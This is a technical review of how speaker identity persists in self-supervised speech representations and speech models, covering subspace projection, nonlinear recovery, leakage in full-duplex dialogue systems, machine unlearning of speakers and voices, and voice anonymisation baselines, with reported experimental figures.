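The standard version of HuBERT represents each frame as 768 numbers, or a point in 768-dimensional space. If the voice moved the point only in certain directions and the speech sound moved it only in others, engineers could remove the speaker's identity and keep the words. Ideally, the two sets of directions would be orthogonal, or at right angles, so that moving along one would leave the position along the other unchanged.

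Liu and colleagues found that the main directions of variation between speakers were nearly perpendicular to those between phones (individual speech sounds, such as the vowel in "cat") in the larger CPC model. They averaged all the frames from each of 40 speakers and, separately, all the frames of each of 39 phones. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to each set of averages. They compared each of the top 20 speaker directions with the phone direction most nearly parallel to it. The absolute cosine between the two, which is 0 for perpendicular directions, averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26.

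Such pairwise comparisons treat a direction that separates speakers strongly the same as one that barely separates them. Mohamed and colleagues therefore proposed a single score. They remove the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the most important, and measure how much of the variation between phones remains. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 if the subspaces are fully orthogonal and lower if removing the speaker directions also removes variation between phones. All six trained models they tested, including HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, scored high. An untrained CPC network scored much lower, so at least in that design, the separation comes from training.

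A likely reason is that knowing who is speaking barely helps predict which sound comes next. A model that predicts speech well may represent such independent information separately. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, tested this idea on languages in which a syllable's pitch pattern changes a word's meaning. Tone and speaker both affect pitch, and their subspaces were somewhat less orthogonal than those of phones and speakers. The tone and phone subspaces were most nearly orthogonal in Mandarin, less so in Vietnamese and least in Thai, which matches how statistically independent tones and phones are in each language. Gubian and colleagues acknowledge that three languages are too few to settle the matter.

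They also found that a wav2vec 2.0 model identifies speakers about equally well whether or not they speak the language it was trained on. Speaking a language missing from a model's training data therefore gives people no added privacy.

### Projecting the speaker out

If the subspaces are orthogonal, removing the speaker takes one line of algebra. For a frame z and a speaker direction v of length 1,

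z′ = z − (zᵀv)v.

The term zᵀv measures how far z extends along v, and subtracting that amount in the direction of v removes that component from z. Suppose z consists of two numbers, the first depending on the voice and the second on the sound, so that v = (1, 0). One person's vowel might be (3, 4) and another's (−2, 4). After projection both are (0, 4), so the speakers are indistinguishable. For a subspace with many directions, the software repeats the step for each.

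Liu and colleagues removed all 40 speaker directions from the larger CPC model and then trained a new classifier on the result. The error in identifying the speaker of a single frame rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while the error in identifying the phone barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.4%. The directions had been computed from the averages of the same 40 people the classifier had to identify. When they were computed from 251 other people instead, the speaker error rose to only 65.5%. The classifier still identified the speaker of more than a third of the frames, compared with about one in forty by guessing.

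*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compared five ways of finding the speaker subspace in HuBERT. The best overall was LEACE, which rescales the space so that the representations vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the speaker labels, and then reverses the rescaling. Before removal, a linear classifier assigned 79.9% of frames to the right one of 40 speakers. Its accuracy fell to 2.7%, about chance, when LEACE learned the subspace from those same speakers, but only to 54.4% when LEACE learned it from 40 other people.

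The averages of 40 speakers can differ in at most 39 directions, and a new speaker may differ from them in other directions. Naowarat and colleagues therefore learned the subspace from 1,172 people and removed progressively more of HuBERT's 768 dimensions.

| Dimensions removed | Frames assigned to the right speaker | Phone error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% |
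| 300 | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |

Removing several hundred dimensions preserves the words surprisingly well, but it also leaves some information about the speaker. With 300 dimensions removed, 11.3% of single frames are still matched to the right person, and a real attacker would have many frames. At that rate, about 23 of the 200 frames in four seconds of speech would be matched to the right person, while each of the other 39 people would receive fewer than five on average. Choosing the person with the most matches could then identify the speaker, unless the wrong matches were concentrated on one similar voice. Naowarat and colleagues did not test this, and errors in neighbouring frames are surely related, so the calculation shows only that the single-frame figure can understate the risk of identification.

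How well an organisation can remove speaker identity from its stored vectors depends heavily on whether the speakers are known. If it has labelled speech from everyone in its files, it can fit the removal to those people and defeat a simple linear classifier. It must then repeat the fitting for each new customer and hold identified recordings of everyone whose identity it wants to hide.

Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Eta-WavLM*, avoid the need for speaker labels by using an embedding of each recording. They compute an ECAPA-TDNN embedding, shorten it to a vector d of 128 numbers, and predict from it the part of each WavLM frame s that depends on the speaker. They then subtract this part:

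η = s − (Aᵀd + b),

where the matrix A and the vector b come from a least-squares fit to the LibriSpeech audiobook recordings. A classifier that had identified ten speakers with 82.3% accuracy was right 55.7% of the time on the new vectors. Ruggiero and colleagues call these vectors speaker-independent, partly because a two-dimensional plot of them no longer showed a cluster for each person. But guessing among ten people would be right only about 10% of the time, so most of the identifying information remained although the plot did not show it. The vectors did improve their voice conversion system, for which they need only weaken the original voice.

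### Why a nonlinear attacker may still succeed

Most of these tests used linear classifiers, which can only divide the space with flat boundaries. LEACE provably stops such classifiers from recovering the erased information in the data used to fit it, but an attacker can use classifiers with curved boundaries.

A method that removes differences between speakers' averages can still leave the speakers distinguishable. Suppose one speaker's frames fall at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both speakers have the average (0, 0), so the method leaves all four points where they are. No straight line separates the two speakers, but multiplying each point's two numbers does, because the product is 1 for the first speaker and −1 for the second. In real speech, two people might have the same average pitch and loudness, but one might get louder as their pitch rises while the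 other gets quieter.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, used nonlinear classifiers to partly recover traits such as gender from text representations after other researchers' methods had erased them. This worked even against methods designed to resist such classifiers. Some of those methods map the data into a richer space and erase linearly there, so an attacker can get around them by looking for nonlinear patterns in that space. Their own method, Obliviator, reduces a general measure of statistical dependence in small steps. It withstood their attacks, but the vectors became less useful as erasure progressed.

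*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves when an attribute can be completely erased without losing other information. The method trains an encoder to produce a vector with no statistical trace of the attribute, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that vector plus the attribute. If both succeed perfectly, no classifier can recover the attribute from the vector, and the vector keeps all the other information. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of the rest of the content, and training only approaches the ideal. Independence and near-perfect training are both harder to achieve for speaker identity than for the traits in the paper's experiments. A trait such as gender had two values in the data, while a voice collection may contain thousands of people, and each person's voice goes together with an accent and a way of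 speaking.

Removing a trait from a speech representation harms transcription when the recogniser relies on that trait to identify words. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech software, describes two attempts to remove traits, with different results. Krishnan and colleagues erased linearly encoded gender from the final layers of speech recognisers with little effect on transcription. When Parekh partially removed an accent subspace from a recogniser, word errors increased overall and the gap between accents widened, because the recogniser used accent information to identify words.

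### Single directions for pitch and loudness

Some of the directions that carry speaker identity correspond to measurable properties of the voice. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) averaged WavLM's frames over each utterance, found the 50 directions with the most variation, and compared each with voice measurements. The top direction tracked pitch and gender, along with jitter, the small irregularities in the timing of the vocal folds. The next tracked loudness and speaking rate, and the fourth tracked the second formant.

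To find out whether these directions control the voice, they shifted every frame of an utterance along one of them and turned the result back into sound. If v(i) is a direction and σ(i) the standard deviation of the data along it, the shifted frame is

x′ = x + α · σ(i) · v(i),

where α sets the size of the shift. Moving along the first direction changed the average pitch to anywhere between 100 and 300 hertz, roughly from a low male voice to a high female one, while loudness changed by only about 5 decibels. Moving along the second changed loudness between 40 and 70 decibels. The second and third formants also responded to their own directions. Jitter and the first formant did not respond in any regular way, so a direction can correlate with a trait without controlling it.

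Janse van Rensburg and colleagues propose changing two or three WavLM dimensions to anonymise a voice, but leave open whether this would hide the speaker's identity. It is unlikely to, because a classifier still assigned 40% of single frames to the right speaker after Naowarat and colleagues had removed 40 dimensions from HuBERT. The change would make the voice sound different to a listener, which may give the speaker a false sense of safety. The correlations are also based on only 100 carefully chosen utterances by ten people for each of the two evaluation sets.

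### Identity in models that hold a conversation

Voice assistants used to transcribe a request and pass the text to a language model. Newer systems feed the sound directly into the language model as vectors or codes. *The Model Hears You* compares the two designs and warns that the direct one keeps details that transcription drops, such as intonation, which could be used to infer who is speaking. An attacker may not need to build a classifier. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) points out that inferring personal traits from speech used to require training a model for each trait, whereas an audio language model may have learned to associate speech with such traits during its general training.

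*Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looks for speaker identity in two full-duplex systems, Moshi and SALM-Duplex, which listen and speak at the same time. The user's audio passes through an encoder into a language model that runs throughout the conversation. Each layer of the language model computes hidden states, which are vectors that encode the audio it has received. Users never see these vectors, but the company running the system can store them, possibly for longer than the audio and the transcript.

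The researchers trained ECAPA-TDNN recognisers on these hidden states instead of on audio and measured the equal error rate (50% is chance). They tested SALM-Duplex with two encoders, one trained to reconstruct speech and the system's original one, which started from a speech recogniser. The last column gives the results when they anonymised the voice before it reached the language model.

| System | Encoder's original task | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers averaged | All layers, anonymised voice |
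|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Reconstruction | 7.3% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 36.9% |
| SALM-Duplex | Reconstruction | 7.5% | 14.0% | 20.1% | 11.2% | 41.0% |
| SALM-Duplex | Transcription | 24.6% | 28.6% | 32.1% | 28.5% | 34.6% |

Moshi's 6.4% is within the range that Kacprzak and colleagues measured on undisguised recordings, although with a different attacker.

The encoder's training explains much of the difference between the systems. An encoder trained for reconstruction must produce codes that a decoder can turn back into the original sound. If it drops the timbre, the rebuilt voice is wrong and the loss rises, so training preserves the voice. An encoder trained for transcription must produce the same text whoever is talking. Details of the voice don't improve its score and can interfere with transcription, so training tends to weaken them. But transcription doesn't require removing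 them completely, and an error rate of 28.5% is still well below chance. The two SALM-Duplex encoders also differ in design, because one outputs discrete codes and the other continuous vectors, so training may not account for the entire gap.

In SALM-Duplex, speaker information weakens from the first layer to the last, while in Moshi it is equally strong in every layer. Moshi models the user's audio stream as well as its own, which may be why its later layers retain this information. Kuzmin and colleagues do not test this explanation.

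Some of the leakage may come from the text being read rather than the voice. The test speech came from LibriSpeech, whose readers are partly recognisable by the books they read. In *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026), an attacker who had only the sequence and length of the speech sounds reached an error rate of 23.7% on LibriSpeech. This could account for much of the leakage behind the 28.5%, but not for Moshi's 6.4%.

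Linkability was 0.90 out of 1 for Moshi and 0.79 for SALM-Duplex with the reconstruction encoder. It rose steeply within the first few turns of a dialogue. Each turn gives the attacker more speech to average, so a long helpline call exposes the caller more than a short request.

Kuzmin and colleagues tried two ways of protecting the user, both based on a live anonymisation program called Stream-Voice-Anon. Anon-W2W converts the user's speech to another voice before it reaches the system's usual encoder, and works with both Moshi and SALM-Duplex. Anon-W2F replaces SALM-Duplex's encoder with one that anonymises the codes directly, which avoids synthesising new audio but requires retraining the language model. Anon-W2F gave the highest error rate, 41.0%. The systems still began to answer within 0.8 seconds, but their answers got worse. A score for how closely the meaning of a text reply matched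 the expected one fell from 0.50 to 0.39 for Moshi with Anon-W2W, and from 0.45 to 0.39 for SALM-Duplex with Anon-W2F.

The protection also weakened during a conversation. Over ten turns, linkability rose from 0.17 to 0.33 for Moshi with Anon-W2W and from 0.10 to 0.22 for SALM-Duplex with Anon-W2F. These figures probably overstate the protection from anonymisation, because the tests used only a lazy-informed attacker. The speech was also read aloud, so the results may not hold for natural conversation.

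Hiding the speaker's identity does not necessarily hide other traits. In *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, Sepanta and Brutti (2026) trained a classifier to infer demographic and emotional traits at successive stages of systems that connect speech to a language model, and tried masking chosen traits. How much leaked and how well masking worked depended on the trait and the stage. An engineer who has shown that masking removes gender from an encoder's output would therefore still have to test for emotion, and test again at each later stage.

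Some systems have a good reason to recognise voices. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers assistants shared by several people, such as members of a household. If one person tells the assistant about a confidential appointment and another later asks what is on the calendar, the assistant must detect that a different person is asking to keep the appointment private. An assistant that could not tell its users apart would protect them from the company that runs it, but it could reveal one user's private information to another.

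## Removing a speaker from a trained model

An organisation can delete a customer's recordings, transcripts and stored vectors and still run a speech recogniser trained on them. Training adjusts the model's parameters a little after each batch of recordings. The finished model consists only of those parameters, so deleting the recordings afterwards does not change it.

A trained model still reflects a speaker's recordings after they are deleted, as a stored average does. Suppose a program stores only the average pitch of three speakers, whose voices are at 100, 120 and 200 hertz. The average is 140. Deleting the third speaker's file does not change it, although the other two speakers average 110. Anyone who knows the deleted value can subtract it and correct the average. This does not work for a neural network, because each adjustment during training depends on all the earlier ones, including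 those that the deleted recordings caused.

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been part of its training. *Alexa, can you forget me?* (Koudounas, Savelli and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions: the forget set contains every recording by the people who want their data removed, and the retain set contains the rest of the training data. Researchers then train a comparison model, often called the gold model, from scratch on the retain set alone. An unlearning method tries to bring the original model close to the gold model with much less computation than retraining. The gold model serves mainly to check unlearning methods in research, since a company that could retrain after every request would not need those methods.

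One such check is membership inference, an attack that tests whether a given person or recording was in a model's training data. A common version uses the model's loss, which is usually lower on recordings the model was trained on. Membership itself can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a recogniser only on patients with Parkinson's disease, a successful attack reveals a diagnosis. Unlearning has to bring the attack's score down to what the same attack achieves on the gold model, which can be better than guessing because some voices resemble the training data by chance.

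### Three goals that share a name

Researchers use the term "unlearning" for several aims. *Speech Unlearning* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) distinguishes sample unlearning, which removes chosen recordings, from class unlearning, which removes a whole category, such as a keyword or a speaker. Work on voice cloning has the further aim of stopping a model from reproducing a particular voice at all.

| Goal | Sign of success | What may remain |
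|---|---|---|
| Forget a recording | An attack cannot tell that the recording was in the training data | The influence of the speaker's other recordings |
| Forget a speaker's influence | The model behaves like one retrained without that person | The ability to represent or imitate the voice from a new recording |
| Be unable to represent or imitate a voice | The output does not resemble the voice, even when a user supplies a sample | Other traces of the person's recordings |

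Achieving one of these goals does not achieve the others. Even a gold model can capture the voice of someone whose recordings were not in its training data, just as speaker embeddings work for new speakers. Conversely, engineers can block a voice cloning system from imitating someone without removing the effect of that person's recordings on its parameters.

### Keywords, speakers and spoken commands

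Most unlearning methods continue training with a changed objective. Cheng and Amiri write it as

f′ = the model that minimises L_f(D_f) + λ · L_r(D_r),

where D_f is the forget set, D_r the retain set, L_f a loss that falls as the model forgets, L_r a loss that falls as it performs well on the other data, and λ the weight given to the latter. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses ordinary training on the forget set and sets λ to 0. Random labelling trains the model to give wrong answers for the forget set and right ones for the retain set. SalUn does the same but changes only the most relevant parameters. Bad teaching trains the model to copy an incompetent model on the forget set and the original on the retain set. SCRUB first raises the error on the forget set and then repairs performance on the rest.

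They tested these methods on speaker identification with VoxCeleb1, using versions of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. The table gives the average accuracy after removing whole speakers.

| Method | Forgotten speakers | Retained speakers | Original test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 87.3% | 68.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 14.5% | 17.1% | 10.7% |
| Random labelling | 40.9% | 52.7% | 52.3% |
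| Bad teaching | 41.4% | 48.0% | 42.5% |
| SCRUB | 39.3% | 40.2% | 37.4% |
| SalUn | 44.3% | 45.7% | 45.1% |

These removal methods mostly damaged the model's ability to identify anyone. Accuracy fell almost as much for speakers the model was supposed to retain as for those it was supposed to forget. Random labelling produced the largest gap between the two groups, at only 12 percentage points.

The same study's results for keyword spotting, in which a model detects commands such as "Okay Google", are harder to interpret. Unlearning individual recordings by random labelling lowered accuracy on them only from 97.4% to 95.1%. Cheng and Amiri count this as a failure because they take chance accuracy as the ideal. But the original model scored 96.1% on test recordings it had not trained on, so a model retrained without the forgotten recordings would probably get most of them right too. Their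 membership attack, which is more informative here, classified 17.3% of the forgotten recordings as outside the training data before unlearning and 39.2% afterwards, so random labelling removed some traces that accuracy did not reveal.

Koudounas and colleagues train gold models, so they don't have to choose an ideal score. Their benchmark, UnSLU-BENCH, covers spoken commands in English, Italian, German and French. The models must identify what the speaker wants, such as playing music or setting an alarm. The researchers randomly chose speakers with at least 100 recordings each, who together supplied 2.5% to 5% of the data, and tested eight unlearning methods.

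On SLURP, an English collection with 60 types of command, the original wav2vec 2.0 model had an F1 score of 1.00 on the forgotten speakers' recordings, while the gold model had 0.71. The membership attack scored 0.63 on the original model and 0.51 on the gold model, where 0.5 is chance. None of the eight unlearning methods brought the original model close to the gold model. F1 on the forgotten recordings stayed at or above 0.97, and the attack score stayed at or above 0.60.

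Excessive forgetting can also expose people. On the Italian collection, a method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training reduced one model's F1 on the forgotten speakers from 0.89 to 0.001, far below the gold model's 0.57. The attack score rose from 0.63 to 0.93 because the model now failed noticeably on these speakers in particular. A light version of bad teaching did much better on the same model, with an F1 of 0.65 and an attack score of 0.52, compared with the gold model's attack score of 0.53. However, it had almost no effect on the English wav2vec 2.0 model, so a company cannot assume that a method tested on one system will work on another.

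### Removing five speakers from a recogniser

A transcription system should not need to know who is speaking, so it is a promising place to remove speakers without harming the service. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with a HuBERT model that the researchers had trained to transcribe VCTK, a collection of English read speech. They divided its 108 usable speakers into 95 to retain, 5 to forget and 8 only for testing. They trained the original model on the first two groups and the gold model on only the 95.

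They first attached a speaker head, a small classifier, to layer 6 of HuBERT's 12 Transformer layers. They froze the rest of the model and trained the head to identify the training speakers, which gave each utterance a speaker embedding. They then found the centre of each forgotten speaker's cluster using K-means clustering, which divides points into groups and places a centre at the average of each.

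Next, they unfroze the HuBERT encoder and trained it to move the forgotten speakers' utterances away from these centres. For an utterance with embedding z and cluster centre c, the dispersion loss is

L = softplus((cos(z, c) − m) / τ), where softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ).

The margin m, set to 0, determines how far an utterance must move from its centre, and τ determines how sharply the loss responds. If τ is 0.1, an utterance with a cosine of 0.9 to its centre has a loss of about 9. At a cosine of 0 the loss is 0.69, and at −0.5 it is below 0.01. The loss therefore has less effect on an utterance once it has left its cluster. The full objective also includes the ordinary transcription loss on the retain set and a term that keeps the other speakers' embeddings stable.

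The researchers tested the result on recordings of the forgotten speakers that no model had trained on, so a successful attack had to detect the person's influence and could not rely on memorised recordings.

| Model | Word error rate, forgotten speakers | Word error rate, new speakers | Membership attack, forgotten speakers | Membership attack, retained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 7.7% | 60.1% | 70.4% |
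| Gold | 11.1% | 7.1% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.6% | 6.6% | 64.4% | 78.0% |
| SCRUB | 99.6% | 6.3% | 43.0% | 77.6% |
| Bad teaching | 7.9% | 6.5% | 53.4% | 74.2% |
| Dispersion loss | 9.6% | 7.3% | 52.6% | 74.8% |

The dispersion loss brought the attack's accuracy almost exactly to its level on the gold model, and the model still transcribed the five people's speech well. Bad teaching came within a percentage point of the same score, a difference that means little with only five forgotten speakers. The attack's accuracy on the 95 people who had not asked for removal also rose, from 70.4% to 74.8%. Ok and colleagues treat a high score on this group as a sign that its identity information survived, but those people may reasonably see it as a loss of privacy. The attack used a linear classifier, and a nonlinear one might recover more identity information.

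Gradient ascent failed because it maximises a speaker-identification loss that has no upper limit. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the speaker head gives to the right person. As p approaches zero, training can keep raising the loss by distorting the person's speech further. The transcription loss doesn't protect the forgotten speakers' words because it covers only the retain set. The model transcribed strangers normally but got nearly every word wrong for the five people it was supposed to forget. Anyone with a recording of one of them could guess from the garbled transcript that the person had asked for removal, and the membership attack did become more accurate.

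### Why the encoder still captures the voice

Ok and colleagues also ran the membership attack on each layer separately. At layer 6, its accuracy was 0.75 on the original model and about 0.52 on the gold model. This gap is the effect of training on the five speakers, and it is why the researchers placed the speaker head at that layer. In the early layers, however, accuracy was above 0.80 on both models. The attack could separate the five speakers from other people even in the gold model, which had never trained on their recordings, because the early layers preserve the sound of any voice.

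The dispersion loss lowered the attack's accuracy in those layers only slightly, so someone with the unlearned encoder can still recognise a forgotten speaker in new recordings by probing an early layer. Unlearning removed evidence that these five people had contributed to the training data, but it did not make their voices unidentifiable, and retraining the model from scratch without their recordings would not do so either.

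### How a short sample restores a removed voice

The difference matters most in zero-shot text-to-speech, in which a system reads any text aloud in the voice of a sample a few seconds long, without further training on that voice. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove ten speakers from VoiceBox, which they had trained on about 50,000 hours of speech by some 7,000 people. They measured the cosine similarity between the speaker embeddings of the sample and the output. Between two real recordings, this similarity averaged 0.66 for the same speaker and 0.09 for different speakers.

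The original VoiceBox system imitated the ten speakers with a similarity of 0.708. Retraining it from scratch without them lowered this only to 0.687. The retrained system could still clone these speakers, even though it had forgotten them perfectly by the usual definition. VoiceBox learns from thousands of speakers how to continue in whatever voice it receives, and this ability carries over to new voices. The voice sample supplies the pitch and timbre, so the parameters do not have to store anything about the individual.

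Kim and colleagues therefore trained the system to respond differently to samples from the ten speakers. Their method, teacher-guided unlearning, uses a frozen copy of the original system as a teacher. Given text without a voice sample, the teacher reads it in a random voice. The new system θ⁻ then learns to produce this speech when it receives the same text y with a sample x of a forgotten speaker:

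θ⁻(x, y) ≈ θ(y),

where θ is the teacher. Training on the other speakers continues as before, to preserve the ability to imitate them. Similarity fell to 0.169 for the forgotten speakers and only from 0.649 to 0.631 for other people. The word error rate stayed near 2.5%. Twenty-five listeners rated the similarity of the forgotten voices at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44.

The method worked about as well on a speaker who had never been in the training data, lowering similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. It therefore blocks a particular voice whether or not the model was trained on it. To do this, the system must treat that person's samples differently from everyone else's, so its parameters must now contain some way of recognising the voice.

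An attacker who can retrain the system may undo the block. Further training with 15 minutes of audio from each forgotten speaker restored similarity to 0.735, although the system then imitated other people badly. With one minute each, similarity stayed at 0.162. Kim and colleagues regard the 15-minute result as building a new system for those speakers rather than recovering the old one, but either way the system can imitate their voices again. An attacker with only a short sample can instead use an unaltered cloning system.

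The method was less effective on a different system, F5-TTS. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, found that it lowered similarity only from 0.657 to 0.510 after 430 hours of training on two graphics processors. Their alternative, TruS, needs no training. While the system generates speech, TruS compares the system's internal vectors for the protected speaker with an average over other people and subtracts the component along the difference. This lowered similarity to 0.477 for speakers in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for others. Both results leave a considerable resemblance. TruS also works only if the operator runs it, so someone who downloads the model can leave it out.

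### Many people and repeated requests

A public service might receive thousands of removal requests, and blocking becomes harder as the list grows. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) trained another system, StyleTTS2, to produce a retained speaker's voice when given a sample of a forgotten speaker. An additional loss pushed the output away from the forgotten voices. They measured separation as the probability that a random output for a retained speaker resembles that speaker's sample more closely than a random output for a forgotten speaker resembles the forgotten speaker's sample. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

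| Speakers to forget | Similarity, retained speakers | Similarity, forgotten speakers | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

These similarities come from a different recogniser than the one Kim and colleagues used, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute the decline to crowding, because with 100 forgotten speakers, moving the output away from one tends to move it towards another. They also measured each output's similarity to the closest of the other forgotten speakers, which averaged 0.91 with 100 people to forget. A high figure is expected because somebody in a group of 100 is likely to sound similar, and it was 0.94 for both the unaltered system and an ideal filter that replaced every forbidden sample.

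Removal requests also arrive one at a time. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied existing methods to VoiceBox repeatedly and found that removing each new speaker restored the model's ability to imitate earlier ones. Each round of training rewards the model for imitating people well in general, and if a company has deleted the earlier speakers' recordings, nothing in the training keeps those voices blocked. The company could prevent this by keeping the recordings, but that would defeat the purpose of the speakers' requests to delete them.

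The CORTIS method avoids storing the recordings. It keeps a summary of how the parameters changed during earlier removals and projects later changes away from those directions, much as other researchers projected speaker directions out of stored vectors. After five successive requests, all five speakers had a similarity below 0.18. However, the stored summary still derives from the speakers' recordings, and a public service would face many more than five requests.

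### Forgetting spoken facts

A speech model can also memorise what people said. Liu (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, separates this from memorising voices. Liu trained Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that answers spoken questions in text, on facts about some 800 fictitious people. Some facts were private, such as telephone numbers and salaries, and others were harmless, such as hobbies. Liu tested the model by repeating the training questions in different synthetic voices, so a correct answer showed that the model had stored the fact and would give it to anyone who asked.

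After 40 passes through the data, the model disclosed 49.4% of the private facts. Fifteen passes of gradient ascent reduced this to 9.7%, while accuracy on the harmless facts fell only from 65.3% to 62.1%. Ten further passes reduced disclosure to 1.0% but also lowered accuracy to 37.0%. A model retrained without the private facts disclosed 0.7% of them and answered 70.4% of the harmless questions correctly. Gradient ascent worked better here than in Ok and colleagues' recogniser, partly because Liu used very small steps and could stop before it damaged much else in the model.

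Liu also trained the model to refuse private questions, which may hide a fact without removing it. Work on text models suggests that even a wrong answer to a direct question is weak evidence of forgetting. In *ShadowBench* (2026), unlearning made one model worse at answering questions that named the subject, but most of the model's indirect associations with that subject survived. None of these tests covers the voice, and a model that has lost every private fact about a caller can still compute vectors that identify the caller from a new recording.

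Su, Yan and Le (2026), in *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition*, use "unlearning" to mean leaving chosen participants' words out of a meeting transcript. Their system needs voice samples of the people who opt out, so that it can detect when they are talking and suppress the vectors that carry their words. The share of those people's words that reached the transcript fell from 72.3% to 48.2% in English meetings, and the share of their characters fell from 73.6% to 27.3% in Mandarin meetings. The system leaves the vectors that carry speaker identity unchanged, because the transcript must still show who spoke and when.

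## Replacing the voice: how speaker anonymisation works

Speaker anonymisation changes the speech itself, ideally before anyone else stores it or trains a model on it, whereas unlearning changes a model already trained on someone's speech. The software produces a new recording with the same words in the voice of a pseudo-speaker, who may be a real person, a blend of several people or entirely artificial. A call centre could then send its calls to an outside company for transcription or emotion analysis without disclosing the callers' voices.

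Anonymisation methods differ mainly in how much of the original sound they reuse. Reusing more preserves more of the speaker's tone and feeling, but also leaves more information that an attacker could use to identify the speaker.

### Moving the resonances

The simplest systems use signal processing and need no training data. One of them has been a baseline in every VoicePrivacy Challenge since 2020. It shifts the resonances of the voice by an amount set by a number called the McAdams coefficient. As Tomashenko and colleagues describe it, the software first applies linear predictive coding to each frame, estimating each audio sample from the samples just before it. The weights in this estimate describe the resonances of the vocal tract, and the error, called the residual, contains mostly the buzz of the vocal folds.

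The software expresses the frequency of each resonance as an angle φ between 0 and π, where π stands for half the sampling rate. It then raises the angle to the power of the McAdams coefficient α:

φ′ = φ^α.

In audio with 16,000 samples per second, a resonance at 500 hertz has an angle of 2π · 500 / 16,000, or 0.196. If α is 0.8, the new angle is 0.272, which corresponds to 692 hertz. A resonance at 3,500 hertz moves down to about 3,284 hertz, and one at 2,546 hertz, where the angle is 1, does not move. The software then combines the new resonances with the original residual.

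The result sounds like a person with a differently shaped vocal tract, but the residual still carries the original pitch and timing. The challenge version draws α at random between 0.5 and 0.9 for each utterance, which can move the 500-hertz resonance to anywhere from 588 to 1,128 hertz. But all the resonances still follow one formula, and a recogniser trained on altered speech can learn to allow for it. Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues report in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* that such an attacker had an equal error rate (EER) of 4.7% on the altered speech and 3.9% on the original, so this disguise gave almost no protection.

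### Swapping the speaker embedding

Most modern systems rely on disentanglement. They split speech into separate representations of content, pitch and speaker, and replace the last of these. An early baseline works as follows:

1. A speech recognition network computes 256 numbers per frame that represent the speech sounds.
2. A pitch tracker measures the fundamental frequency of each frame.
3. A speaker recognition network computes an x-vector of 512 numbers for the utterance.
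4. The software compares this x-vector with a pool of x-vectors from other people, finds the 200 farthest away, picks 100 of them at random and averages them.
5. A vocoder, a network that turns such numbers into sound, synthesises speech from the original content, the original pitch and the new x-vector.

The average of 100 voices belongs to nobody in the pool, so the anonymised voice does not impersonate anyone. But the method works only if all the information about the speaker is in the x-vector, and some of it is also in the content features.

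In the doctoral thesis *Voice Anonymization* (2025), Panariello computed an x-vector from the finished recording and found that it differed from the one the software had given the vocoder. The thesis calls this difference vocoder drift and attributes it to speaker information in the content features, which conflicts with the supplied x-vector and makes the vocoder behave unpredictably. This accidental distortion provided a substantial part of the protection, and an attack that reversed the drift did nearly as well as the best attacks of the time. Panariello concludes that developers should improve the voice conversion itself instead of looking for better ways to alter the x-vector.

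Later systems choose the new embedding in other ways. One baseline uses a generative network to generate an embedding, which must have a cosine distance of more than 0.3 from the original. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) adds randomness to disentangled representations, with a provable privacy guarantee. With the voice conversion system OpenVoice, its highest EER on the 2024 challenge's benchmark was 41.2%, and the word error rate stayed below 4%. Such a guarantee covers only the parts of the speech that the software randomises.

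### Replacing sounds with codes

To reduce the speaker information in the content features, the system in Champion's thesis adds vector quantisation, which replaces each frame's vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Suppose each vector has two numbers and the list contains (0, 4) for one vowel and (5, 0) for another. If two speakers' vectors for the first vowel are (0.3, 3.9) and (−0.4, 4.2), both become (0, 4), and the difference between the voices disappears.

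A short list removes more of the voice but also merges different speech sounds, which causes word errors. Quantisation can also preserve an accent. If someone's accent puts the first vowel closer to (5, 0), the software assigns it the code for the second vowel, and the new voice has the same accent. The vocoder receives these codes, the original pitch and a number that identifies which of the 247 training speakers' voices to use. This system had an EER of 34% in 2024, the highest of the six baselines.

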